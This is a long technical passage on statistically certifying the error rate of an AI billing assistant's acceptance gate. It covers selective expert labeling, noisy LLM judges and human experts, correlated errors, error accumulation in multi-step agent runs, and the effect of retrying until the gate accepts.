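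The best way to divide a fixed number of labels is in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its gold labels. Flagged answers are wrong 44.7% of the time, so their labels have a standard deviation of 0.497, compared with 0.045 for unflagged answers, which are nearly always right. Size times standard deviation is 0.0089 for flagged answers and 0.0443 for unflagged ones, so flagged answers should get 17% of the labels. Each flagged answer is then 11 times as likely to go to an expert as an unflagged one.

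The variance for n labels is then (0.0089 + 0.0443)² / n, or 0.00283 / n, which is 3.5 times smaller than the 0.0099 / n for gold labels alone. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for gold labels alone and 0.25 for tuned prediction-powered inference. The company has to run the judge on about 9,300 accepted answers to find the 167 flagged answers it needs.

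False flags matter much less here because the experts soon correct them. If the judge flagged 5% of the correct answers, selective labeling would still save 60% of the labels, while the tuned method on a random sample would save 10%. The gain also stays at about 3.5-fold when the gate's error rate is lower.

If the company has a graded measure of doubt instead of a flag, it can give every answer its own probability of going to an expert and weight each labeled answer by the inverse of that probability. An answer that had a 10% chance counts ten times, because it stands in for nine similar answers that nobody labeled. Zrnic and Candès develop this approach, with a correction for the model's predictions, in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). It works well when the measure of doubt tracks the errors, but *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that such doubt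 is hard to measure.

Every answer, including those that look safe, must have some chance of going to an expert, or the company would never learn about the errors its judge misses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for rankings of language models. The share of human labels could shrink to zero if the judge were perfect, but otherwise human labeling has to continue at some minimum rate, or the estimates improve more slowly.

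### Why the saving shrinks for an exact certificate

A smaller variance gives a narrower confidence interval if the estimate is roughly normally distributed. The estimate is close to normal in large samples, but only if they contain enough errors of each kind, and the errors that the judge misses are very rare.

Suppose the company labels 167 flagged and 833 unflagged answers, the best allocation, and the gate's true error rate is just above 1%. The 833 unflagged answers contain 1.7 errors on average, but there is an 18% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, the usual formula estimates both the error rate among unflagged answers and its variance as zero, so the estimate includes only the flagged errors, about 0.8% of accepted answers. The upper limit is then typically near 0.91%, and the company certifies a bad gate. Overall, the company certifies such a gate about 17% of the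 time, although the interval is supposed to limit this to 5%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes a model fail more often, labels the failures and reweights them to estimate the original failure rate. On a set of coding tasks where programs could fail in several ways, the amplified samples sometimes missed many of the failures, so the reweighted estimates could fall far below the rate found by direct counting. The estimates could also be far too high when a rare failure turned up once and its weight dominated the result.

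An exact certificate has to allow for missed errors that the sample doesn't contain. For a better gate with a true error rate of 0.5%, the exact test without the judge needs 1,941 labels to have about an 80% chance of certifying a 1% limit. Dividing by 3.5 suggests that about 550 would be enough with the same judge.

The judge catches errors that make up 0.4% of accepted answers. Even if the company knew this figure exactly, it would need about 780 unflagged answers, with at most one error among them, to show that missed errors make up at most 0.6%. In practice, it must bound the error rate in both groups and split the 5% risk between the two bounds. If it assigns 1 percentage point to the flagged answers and 4 to the rest, it needs about 200 flagged and 1,500 unflagged answers, or roughly 1,700 labels, which saves only about an eighth. A better way to combine the groups might save more,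 but the company would still have to show that missed errors are rare enough.

If the judge is fast enough to run before an answer goes out, the company can put it to much better use by making it part of the gate and withholding whatever it flags. In the original example, this withholds another 1.8% of the accepted answers and cuts the error rate among the rest from 1% to 0.2%. The new gate has about an 86% chance of being certified at 1% with 628 labels, whereas no number of labels could have reliably certified the old one. The judge's flags then can't help choose which answers to label, since every answer that gets through is unflagged.

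### Finite-sample bounds with judge labels

The intervals in *PPI++* and *Active Statistical Inference* rely on large-sample approximations. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) gives two bounds that hold at any sample size.

The first is for any bounded loss. It divides the judge-labeled cases into n blocks and attaches one block to each gold-labeled case. For each case it computes

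W = (average judge label in the block) + (gold label − judge label).

The n values of W are independent, and their average is the prediction-powered estimate, so the betting bound applies. But W can range from −1 to 2, while an ordinary loss ranges from 0 to 1, so the largest safe stake for a 1% target is about half what it would be with an ordinary loss. If there are no flags or errors, certification takes about 600 gold labels instead of 300. The company also has to fix λ at 1 unless it sets aside extra labels for tuning, because choosing λ from the same labels would invalidate the proof.

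The second bound is for right-or-wrong labels and uses the exact binomial bound twice. It relies on a simple inequality:

error rate ≤ (share of answers flagged) + (share of answers wrong but unflagged).

The company bounds the first share from the judge labels and the second from the gold labels, splits δ between the two bounds and adds them. False flags count as errors because nothing subtracts them. This makes the bound useless in the billing example, because the 1.79% of accepted answers that the judge flags already exceeds the 1% limit, even without any missed errors.

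A judge with few false flags does better. If it flagged 0.1% of the right answers and the gate's error rate were 0.5%, the flags would use up half of the 1% limit. The company would then have to show that missed errors are at most 0.5% of accepted answers. That takes about 1,260 gold labels even with unlimited judge labels, compared with 1,941 for the ordinary exact test.

Einbinder and colleagues tested both bounds on ImageNet, where the system returned a set of possible labels for each photograph. The set could omit the true label at most 15% of the time, with 90% confidence. A classifier with about 81% accuracy supplied the judge labels. By design, the judge labels never marked a correct set as wrong, so false flags did not weaken the second bound.

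The second bound was the least conservative of the valid methods when there were few gold labels, but the first was better with a few thousand. A version based on the normal approximation was less conservative, but with 130 gold labels it missed the target in 18% of the 100 random splits, more than the permitted 10%. Adding the judge labels to the gold ones without correction also broke the guarantee.

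In their other experiment, a language model read film reviews and stopped as soon as it was confident whether a review was favorable. The limit on accuracy lost by stopping early was 10%, with 99% confidence. With 300 gold labels and 50,000 judge labels, the second bound let the model stop earlier than gold labels alone did at most points, while the first never let it stop early. With 4,000 gold labels, the first bound did better than gold labels alone, and the second no longer did. The limits in both experiments were at least ten times as high as the billing company's.

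### Choosing labels as the answers arrive

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) combines selective labeling with the betting test. Its guarantee is anytime-valid and covers losses that never rise as the setting becomes stricter, such as accepted errors per query. One example in the paper is a safety classifier that decides whether a language model's output may go to the user.

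For each new case, the method chooses a probability q of asking for a label, using only what it knows at that point. With a stake κ, the wealth changes by the factor

1 + κ × (α − labeled × error / q),

where "labeled" is 1 if an expert checked the case and 0 otherwise. An error that had a 10% chance of getting a label counts as ten errors, which makes up for the nine that nobody would have found. The method can also subtract a prediction of the loss and bet only on the remainder. Bad predictions slow the test down but can't make it invalid. Xu and colleagues show that the best q is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given what is known about the case, the same rule as for flagged and unflagged answers.

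The weights also limit what selective labeling can save at a 1% target. The wealth must never fall below zero, so the stake can be at most 1/(1/q − α), where q is the smallest labeling probability in use. For q = 10%, the largest stake is about 0.1, and each case without a recorded error multiplies the wealth by 1.001. If no errors are recorded, the wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 cases, of which the experts label about 300. Labeling at a 5% rate takes twice as many cases and still about 300 labels. So without predictions, the minimum number of labels is about the same as for the zero-failure test, and any additional labels for flagged answers add to it.

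Selective labeling saves labels when errors occur and the method can predict where. Xu and colleagues tested two selective policies in a simulation and on ImageNet, with a 10% risk limit, 95% confidence and labels for 30% of the cases. They compared these policies with labeling everything and with labeling a random 30%. Both selective policies got closer to the best possible setting for the same number of labels, and all the methods exceeded the risk limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

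Later work offers different guarantees. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, also combine selective labeling with predictions and report narrower intervals from fewer labels, but their intervals are valid only in large samples. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for a fixed dataset that may contain wrong labels, and uses predictions to help choose which records to check. It typically needed far fewer checks than other methods that allow continuous monitoring. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) is closest to the billing company's task because it uses judge labels on every case to decide which cases humans should audit, and estimates the average human label.

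*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) adds a large set of artificial cases to a small set of real ones to get guarantees that hold on average. The user sets a worst-case guarantee, say 80%, that holds even if the artificial cases are nothing like the real ones. The method gave useful results with as few as 15 real cases. But with m real cases, the worst-case guarantee can't exceed m/(m + 1) unless the method returns every possible answer. A worst-case guarantee of 99% therefore takes at least 99 real cases, as many as conformal risk control needs without artificial data.

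### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the gold labels. The theorem has four conditions:

- Gold and judge labels are both simply right or wrong.
- The experts label a random sample.
- The estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's biases.
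- The judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Under the last condition, ρ² is at most 0.5. No estimate that meets the other conditions can do better than tuned prediction-powered inference, so the saving is at most 50%, however many judge labels the company collects.

The billing judge meets the last condition because it agrees with the experts on 98.81% of accepted answers, slightly below the 99% of those answers that are right. Its 35% saving is within the limit. An accurate gate makes the condition hard to avoid, because the judge would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the judge's error rate is only a fraction ε of the assistant's, the bound on the gain rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε.

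A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't by itself show that a judge will save labels. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a judge that flags a random 1% of all answers agrees with the experts 98% of the time and gets the overall error rate right, but it saves no labels because its flags are unrelated to the errors.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which language models available in 2024 could reduce the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the factor was close to two in some cases but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict always increased the factor, and raised it slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged a model that was 5% less accurate. Newer models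 are better judges but also harder to judge, and the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

The theorem doesn't cover selective labeling, because the experts no longer label a random sample. This is why the billing company can get a 3.5-fold reduction in variance from a judge that gives at most a 1.5-fold reduction on a random sample. The limit also doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that is given the customer's final invoice may be far more reliable than the assistant that had to predict it.

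## Certifying with labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose a company treats the judge's labels as true and runs the zero-failure test on 299 accepted answers, none of which the judge flags. The test then certifies that the judge would flag at most 1% of accepted answers, not that at most 1% are wrong. If the judge catches only half of the errors and never flags a correct answer, a 1% flag rate means that 2% of accepted answers are wrong.

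Judge labels can also make a good gate fail certification. If the judge marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, a gate that never makes an error has a 0.2% chance of passing 299 answers with none marked wrong.

### From flags to errors

Two rates describe the judge. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of right answers that it flags. Write r for the gate's error rate among accepted answers. Then

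flag rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r.

For a gate exactly at the target, the flag rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. A company that knows both rates can test whether the flag rate is below this level. It can also estimate r by solving the equation for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimate to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models.

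Suppose the billing company's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The judge flags 2.0% of the answers from a perfect gate and 2.88% of the answers from a gate at the 1% error limit. The test depends on that difference of 0.88 percentage points, so a small mistake about the FPR can change the result. If the company thinks the FPR is 1%, it sets the limit on flagged answers at 1.89% and rejects even a perfect gate. If it thinks the FPR is 3%, it sets that limit at 3.87% and can certify a gate with a 2.1% error rate.

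The company has to estimate the FPR from gold labels. With 299 of them, the standard error is 0.81 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. The table shows roughly how many gold labels the company needs for an 80% chance of certifying the 1% limit at 95% confidence. The middle column assumes that the company has unlimited judge labels and knows the TPR exactly.

| True error rate | Gold labels to measure the judge's FPR | Gold labels to test the gate directly |
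|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,530 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 2,400 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 6,100 | 1,941 |

Certification takes more labels with the judge than without it in every row. In the first row, all 1,530 labels would be for accepted answers that turned out to be right, and those labels alone would certify an error rate of about 0.2%.

The TPR is harder to measure than the FPR because measuring it requires wrong answers, and a good gate accepts few of them. If the error rate is 0.2%, a sample of 299 accepted answers has a 55% chance of containing no errors. Even if the sample contained three errors and the judge caught them all, that would show only that the TPR is at least 37%. At a 1% target, the TPR matters less than the FPR, but overestimating it can still make a bad gate look acceptable. If the judge catches 50% of errors and the company believes it catches 90%, a gate with a 1.8% error rate will appear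 to have a 1% error rate.

### Noisy hypothesis testing

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the identity into a test that allows for uncertainty about the judge. It uses a small dataset with both human and judge labels and a large one with judge labels only. The small dataset gives estimates of the TPR and FPR, and these give an estimated flag rate at the limit, L = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. The test certifies the system if the judge's flag rate on the large dataset is below

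L − 1.645 × √( L(1 − L)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ).

Here N is the size of the large dataset, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the small one. The three terms under the root are the variances due to the flag rate, the TPR and the FPR. The factor 1.645 sets the intended risk of a false certificate at 5%.

The paper's main illustration uses simulated data with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a target error rate of 25%. Feng and colleagues also tested small models that classify comments as toxic or hateful, and evaluated the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B. The rate of false certificates stayed at about 5% or below throughout. With a good judge, the noisy test certified acceptable systems more often than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, probably because it also uses the errors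 that people find in the small human-labeled dataset, while the noisy test uses that dataset only to measure the judge. A version of the noisy test given the judge's true rates beat every practical method.

Feng and colleagues derived a condition for when the noisy test beats direct testing in large samples:

(TPR − FPR)² × r(1 − r) > α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/r + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − r).

Suppose the true error rate is half the target and the judge catches 90% of errors. With a 25% target, the noisy test is better if the judge flags fewer than about 5.4% of correct answers. With a 1% target, that limit drops to about 0.22%. We can therefore infer little about the billing gate from the encouraging results at 25%.

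*Noisy but Valid* claims finite-sample control of false certificates in its abstract, but its theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem bounds the risk by 5% plus a remainder of order 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with no stated constant. When the small dataset contains three errors, 1/√n₁ is 0.58, so the remainder could exceed 5%. The proof relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be imprecise when failures are rare. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

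The approximation can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the judge never flags right answers but catches only half of the errors, and the gate's true error rate is just above 1%. The company has 300 gold labels and a very large number of judge labels. There is a 17% chance that the gold labels include at least one error and that the judge catches every error they include. The formula then sets the TPR to 100% and its variance to zero. The expected flag rate at the limit is therefore 1%, but the observed rate is about 0.5%, so the company certifies a bad gate. The 17% chance of this happening is more than three times the permitted risk. In another 5% of samples, the gold labels include no errors and the TPR is undefined.

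The estimate of the FPR can mislead the test too. In an example from the paper's appendix, a classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets and the limit was 30%. In a sample of 25 labeled tweets, the judge happened to flag 9 of the 17 correct classifications, which put the expected flag rate at the limit at 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of the large dataset, so the test certified the classifier. Feng and colleagues picked this example to show that such an error can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

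Limits on the judge's rates can stabilize the estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes a 75% interval for each rate from the human-labeled data and searches for the best-fitting error rate within those intervals. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike, and by up to about 30% with separate rates for different levels of judge confidence. But a 75% interval will miss the true rate fairly often, which biases the estimate. A smaller average error is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false certificate.

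If experts check every flag, the company can compute a finite-sample bound without knowing the FPR. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 accepted answers, of which 20 are wrong. It flags about 218, and the experts confirm that 18 of those are errors. The exact 97.5% upper bound on the share of accepted answers with a confirmed error is 0.28%. The true error rate is the rate of confirmed errors divided by the TPR, so the gate meets the 1% limit if the judge catches at least about 28% of errors. To show that at 97.5% confidence, it is enough to test the judge on three errors representative of those the gate accepts, provided it catches all three. This takes only about 220 expert labels, plus the work of finding the three errors. Finding them in a random sample of accepted answers would take about 1,500 labels, so the company will want to use errors from somewhere else, such as the drafts that the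 gate withheld.

### Errors that get past both the gate and the judge

A judge's error rates on all drafts can differ greatly from its error rates on accepted ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges were more likely to recognize a right answer when the problem was easy, and less likely to catch a wrong answer when it came from a stronger model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such checkers, reports that one checker's catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it checked got stronger. The checker also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

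A gate probably has a similar effect, since it tends to keep easy questions and plausible answers. The judge's FPR and TPR should both be lower on accepted answers than on all drafts. Both changes reduce the number of flags, so the gate looks better than it is. If the FPR is 2% on all drafts but 1% on accepted ones, a gate with 2.1% errors produces the 2.88% flag rate that the company expects at its 1% limit.

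The rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the difference between TPR and FPR for two judges on multiple-choice questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the difference in mathematics was 0.64 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, it was 0.18 and 0.53, respectively. The other judge, Mistral Large, also did much worse on Gemma's biology answers than on Qwen's, so favoritism toward a related model can't fully explain the gap. In one subject, using the same judge rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Any mismatch in the rates biases the estimated error rate by an amount proportional to 1/(TPR − FPR), so the same mismatch causes more bias when the judge is weak.

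The worst case is a judge that misses the same errors as the gate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the judge catches 90 of them, a TPR of 90%. The gate accepts 600 drafts, 6 of them wrong. If 5 of those 6 are among the 10 errors that the judge misses, its TPR on accepted answers is only 17%. With that TPR and an FPR of 2%, the judge would flag answers from a gate with 6% errors as often as the company expects it to flag answers from a gate with 1% errors.

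There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. The paper recommends measuring error rates against true labels for each pair of model and judge. For a gate, the company should measure these rates on the outputs the gate accepts.

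Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one, though some of the 51 may have debatable labels. Using judges from different providers may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that they were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Using a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, a decision model.

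More encouragingly, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) found that a second model can help detect errors that the first repeats every time it is asked the same question. The AUROC of semantic entropy was only 0.36 to 0.54 for these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between attempts. But when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a classifier trained on a second model's internal state improved detection in nearly every test.

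The second model could still miss some of the other 90% of errors, because a judge can approve an answer that it would not have given itself. Only expert labels can show how many it catches. Comparing several judges with one another is no substitute because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent error don't contradict each other, and bounds based on their agreement fail.

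### When the experts are wrong

The same identity applies to expert labels, because experts also make mistakes. If an expert misses a fifth of the errors and never rejects a right answer, a certificate for 1% guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 1.25%.

Salem and colleagues tested their gates with calibration labels flipped at random. With 10% flipped, the gate answered 8.5% of questions, down from 84.9%, and never exceeded its risk limit. They conclude that noisy labels make the method more conservative but not less safe.

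This is true of random flips because there are far more right answers than wrong ones, so most flips turn a right answer into an apparent error. It isn't true of an expert who mostly errs by approving wrong answers, which may be the more common mistake when answers are well written. Random flips are also a serious problem at low error rates. If 1% of labels flip, a gate with a true error rate of 0.2% appears to have an error rate of 1.2%, and it can't be reliably certified at 1% with any sample size. Having a second reviewer check every apparent error removes most of these false alarms, but the company's labels will miss more errors if that reviewer sometimes clears a real one.

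The company may not know how often its experts are wrong, but it can still get a guarantee if it can defend a limit. The limit can take two forms:

- If experts approve a wrong answer in at most a share ε of all accepted answers, the true error rate is at most the observed rate plus ε. With ε = 0.5%, the company has to show that the observed rate is at most 0.5%, which takes 598 labels without an error. If ε is 1% or more, no number of labels can certify a 1% limit.
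- If experts catch at least a share c of the errors, the true error rate is at most the observed rate divided by c. With c = 80%, the observed rate must be at most 0.8%, which takes 373 labels without an error.

Neither bound requires an assumption about false alarms, because they can only raise the observed rate. The second bound can work with much less accurate knowledge, since even c = 50% only doubles the number of labels needed.

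A second expert can raise c. If two experts each miss 20% of errors independently, and the company counts an answer as wrong when either rejects it, together they miss only 4%. The test then requires 311 cases with no rejections. But independence is as doubtful for people as for models. Two experts who learned the refund rules from the same outdated manual will approve the same wrong answers, and the company can't detect these shared mistakes from a high rate of agreement between them.

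### Guaranteeing agreement with people

Another approach is to gate the judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studies judges that decide which of two responses is better. If the judge is confident enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger and more expensive judge, and if the last judge isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. With high probability over calibration sets, the verdicts agree with human preferences at a rate of at least 1−α.

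The method uses the exact binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing. Like COIN's rule, its rule never certifies a threshold if taken literally. To get a confidence score, Jung and colleagues show the judge a few example preferences from one human annotator and ask for a verdict. They repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the resulting probabilities. On a set of summaries, this cut GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.196 to 0.039.

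The experiments used 500 calibration cases and 90% confidence. For the summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 90% met the target in only 42.0% of splits. For conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of splits. It also met its targets more than 90% of the time when the calibration and test cases came from different chatbots. This is some evidence that a judge's reliability transfers to new models, although these targets allowed 10% to 20% disagreement.

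A guarantee of 90% agreement is too weak to supply labels for a 1% certificate, because the judge could be wrong on up to 10% of answers, ten times the error rate the gate is allowed. A much higher target may not be possible for matters of taste. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on the chatbot conversations, an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on the cases the system decided, and 81.5% on those it left undecided. The system was right to leave out the more contested cases, but even on the ones it kept, no judge could match a randomly chosen person much more than 90% of the time.

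Agreement with people is also different from correctness. It is the right measure when the question is which summary people prefer, but the majority can be wrong about whether a customer owes $40, and a judge that repeats its mistake counts as a success under this guarantee. The guarantee covers only the cases that the judge decides. If the billing company used such a judge to label accepted answers, its experts would still have to label the undecided ones, which are probably the most likely to be wrong.

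## Gates in systems that take many steps

So far the billing assistant has given one answer per query. Suppose the company now lets it settle whole complaints, which takes 20 steps, such as finding the account, reading the invoices, looking up the tariff and working out a refund. A single mistake can lead it to send the customer the wrong amount.

### How step errors add up

The probability that a run contains at least one error is at most the sum of the error probabilities at its steps. This is the *union bound*. With a 1% error rate at each of 20 steps, up to 20% of runs can contain an error. The bound holds however the errors are related, and it is exact when no run contains more than one error.

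If each of 20 steps has a 1% error rate and errors at different steps are independent, 18.2% of runs contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^20). If all 20 steps fail on the same 1% of runs, only 1% of runs contain an error. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give the general rule that a run's risk is at least that of its riskiest step and at most the sum of the risks of all its steps.

Most real systems probably fall in between, because a hard complaint tends to be hard at several steps and later steps build on earlier mistakes. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to predict which agents in a group will make errors, using the estimated risk of the agents that passed them information. Tracking risk over several steps raised the AUROC by 0.03 in systems where agents work one after another. Tracking risk this way can improve a success score,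 but it doesn't provide a bound on the error rate.

### Certifying each step or the whole run

To guarantee at most 1% bad runs by dividing the error budget equally among the steps, the company has to show that each step's error rate is at most 0.05%. The zero-failure test then requires 5,990 error-free cases for each step, or 119,800 across all 20 steps.

If the company wants to publish a bound for every step and have all 20 hold at the same time, it must also split the 5% risk among them, which raises the requirement to 11,980 cases per step. It doesn't have to split the risk if it only wants a yes-or-no certificate for the whole run. When the step rates total more than 1%, at least one step must be above 0.05%, and that step passes its test at most 5% of the time.

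The other route is to treat a complete run as one case, which takes 299 clean runs. The steps within a run can then depend on one another in any way, because only the runs must be independent (or exchangeable, for an average guarantee). Opoku and Banahene calibrate their gate on complete runs for this reason. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) does the same for models that reason at length, counting each problem and the model's full attempt at it as one case.

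Testing each step separately also fails good systems far more often than testing whole runs. Suppose each of 20 steps is wrong 0.01% of the time, so that about 0.2% of runs contain an error. The system has a 55% chance of passing the 299-run test. Each step has the same chance of passing its own 5,990-case test, but all 20 must pass. If each step is tested on separate cases, the chance that all 20 pass is about six in a million.

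The company can reduce the checking in the step route by drawing one random step from each of 5,990 runs. If none of those steps is wrong, the average step error rate is at most 0.05%, so the error rates of the 20 steps add up to at most 1%. Experts check about as many steps as in 299 complete runs (5,980), but the company needs 20 times as many runs.

Step certificates are still useful for showing which step is at fault. They also let a company that uses the same invoice reader in five systems test it once, provided the invoices are similar in all five. They may be the only option when each complete run takes hours or costs a lot. With a whole-run certificate, changing any step means testing the whole run again.

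If a system has a gate at each of its 20 steps, and each gate independently accepts 95% of its cases, only 36% of runs finish without help from a person.

The union bound counts every step error, including those that a later step corrects. If a final reconciliation repairs 90% of the errors made at each step, then 20 steps with 1% errors leave at most 2% of runs wrong. The whole-run test already reflects such repairs if the experts judge the final result. But a repair has to come before any irreversible action, since recalculating a refund doesn't bring back money the assistant has already paid out.

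Judging only the final result has the opposite weakness. The assistant might open another customer's account by mistake and still arrive at the right refund. Opoku and Banahene split the share of runs that are accepted and bad into two parts:

accepted bad runs = accepted runs with a visibly wrong result + accepted runs with a good result and an error upstream.

A gate calibrated on final answers controls only how often those answers are wrong. So before labeling anything, the company has to decide whether a run with a correct final answer and a wrong step counts as an error.

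### Why step guarantees do not simply combine

If each of 20 steps is certified to have an error rate of at most 1%, adding the rates bounds the error rate of the whole run at 20%. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives a tighter bound of 18.2%, but Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows that this *product bound* requires each step's error rate to be at most 1% *among runs with no earlier error*. An ordinary step certificate covers all runs, so it supports only the sum.

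Even the sum can fail if an earlier gate changes which cases reach a later step. Suppose the company certifies a second model on all queries. It gets 0.25% of the easy 80% wrong and 4% of the hard 20%, which makes 1% overall. The company then puts a cheaper model in front of it, whose gate accepts all the easy queries. The second model now receives only hard queries and gets 4% of them wrong, although the model itself has not changed.

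Error rates among accepted outputs also can't be added across steps, because each step divides by a different number. Suppose the first step's gate accepts 600 of 1,000 cases, 6 of them wrong, and the second step's gate accepts 100 of those 600, with one new error. Both steps have an error rate of 1% among accepted outputs, which adds up to 2%. But if the second gate keeps all 6 earlier errors, up to 7 of the 100 finished runs are wrong, or 7%. Error rates per query can be added because every step divides by the original 1,000, so the total here is 0.6% plus 0.1%, or 0.7%.

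### Retrying until the gate accepts

Many systems try again when a gate rejects an output. Suppose half the tasks are easy and an assistant gets 99% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 50% right. Suppose also that the gate accepts 80% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones.

With one attempt each at 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tasks, the gate accepts on average 792 right and 0.5 wrong outputs on the easy tasks, and 400 right and 25 wrong outputs on the hard ones. The error rate among accepted outputs is 25.5/1,217.5, or 2.1%.

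If the assistant retries until the gate accepts an output, an easy task ends in a wrong output with probability 0.0005/0.7925, or 0.06%, and a hard one with probability 0.025/0.425, or 5.9%. Every task now ends in an accepted output, so the overall error rate is the average of the two, 3.0%. The error rate rises because hard tasks now make up half of the accepted outputs, up from 35% without retries, even though the gate is no worse at judging any single output.

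| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted output | Error rate among accepted outputs | Accepted errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Retrying may well be worth it, since it raises the share of tasks with a correct, accepted output from 60% to 97%. But if the company had certified this gate at 2.5% on single attempts, the certificate would not cover using the gate with retries.

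Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for one task. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If attempts at the same task are independent, the chance of ending with a right output after at most N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

For the hard tasks, a is 0.4 and s is 0.425, so the chance cannot exceed 94.1%. More attempts raise the chance that an output is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted output on a given task is right.

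Real tasks vary more in difficulty than those in this example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and retries are concentrated on those.

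If the assistant can never solve a task, a gate that accepts 5% of wrong outputs will release one within 20 attempts 64% of the time. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) compare waiting for a good score to p-hacking, in which a researcher repeats an analysis until the result looks significant. They prove that if every attempt has at least some fixed chance of a misleading score, the system will eventually release a wrong output on a task it can never solve.

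Their remedy is to collect wrong outputs that scored well and rank each new score against that pool. The resulting p-values feed a betting test like the one described earlier, and the system releases its current output once the test's wealth reaches 1/α. This limits the chance of releasing anything on a task the system can't reliably solve, assuming wrong outputs on those tasks score no better than the pool.

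Limiting the release rate on unsolvable tasks to α doesn't directly limit the error rate among released outputs. Suppose the system can't solve a fifth of tasks, α is 5%, and the system releases an output on half of the tasks it can solve. Then up to 1% of all tasks end in a release on an unsolvable task, and 40% end in a release on a solvable one. Unsolvable tasks could account for up to 2.4% of released outputs, and any errors on solvable tasks would add to that.

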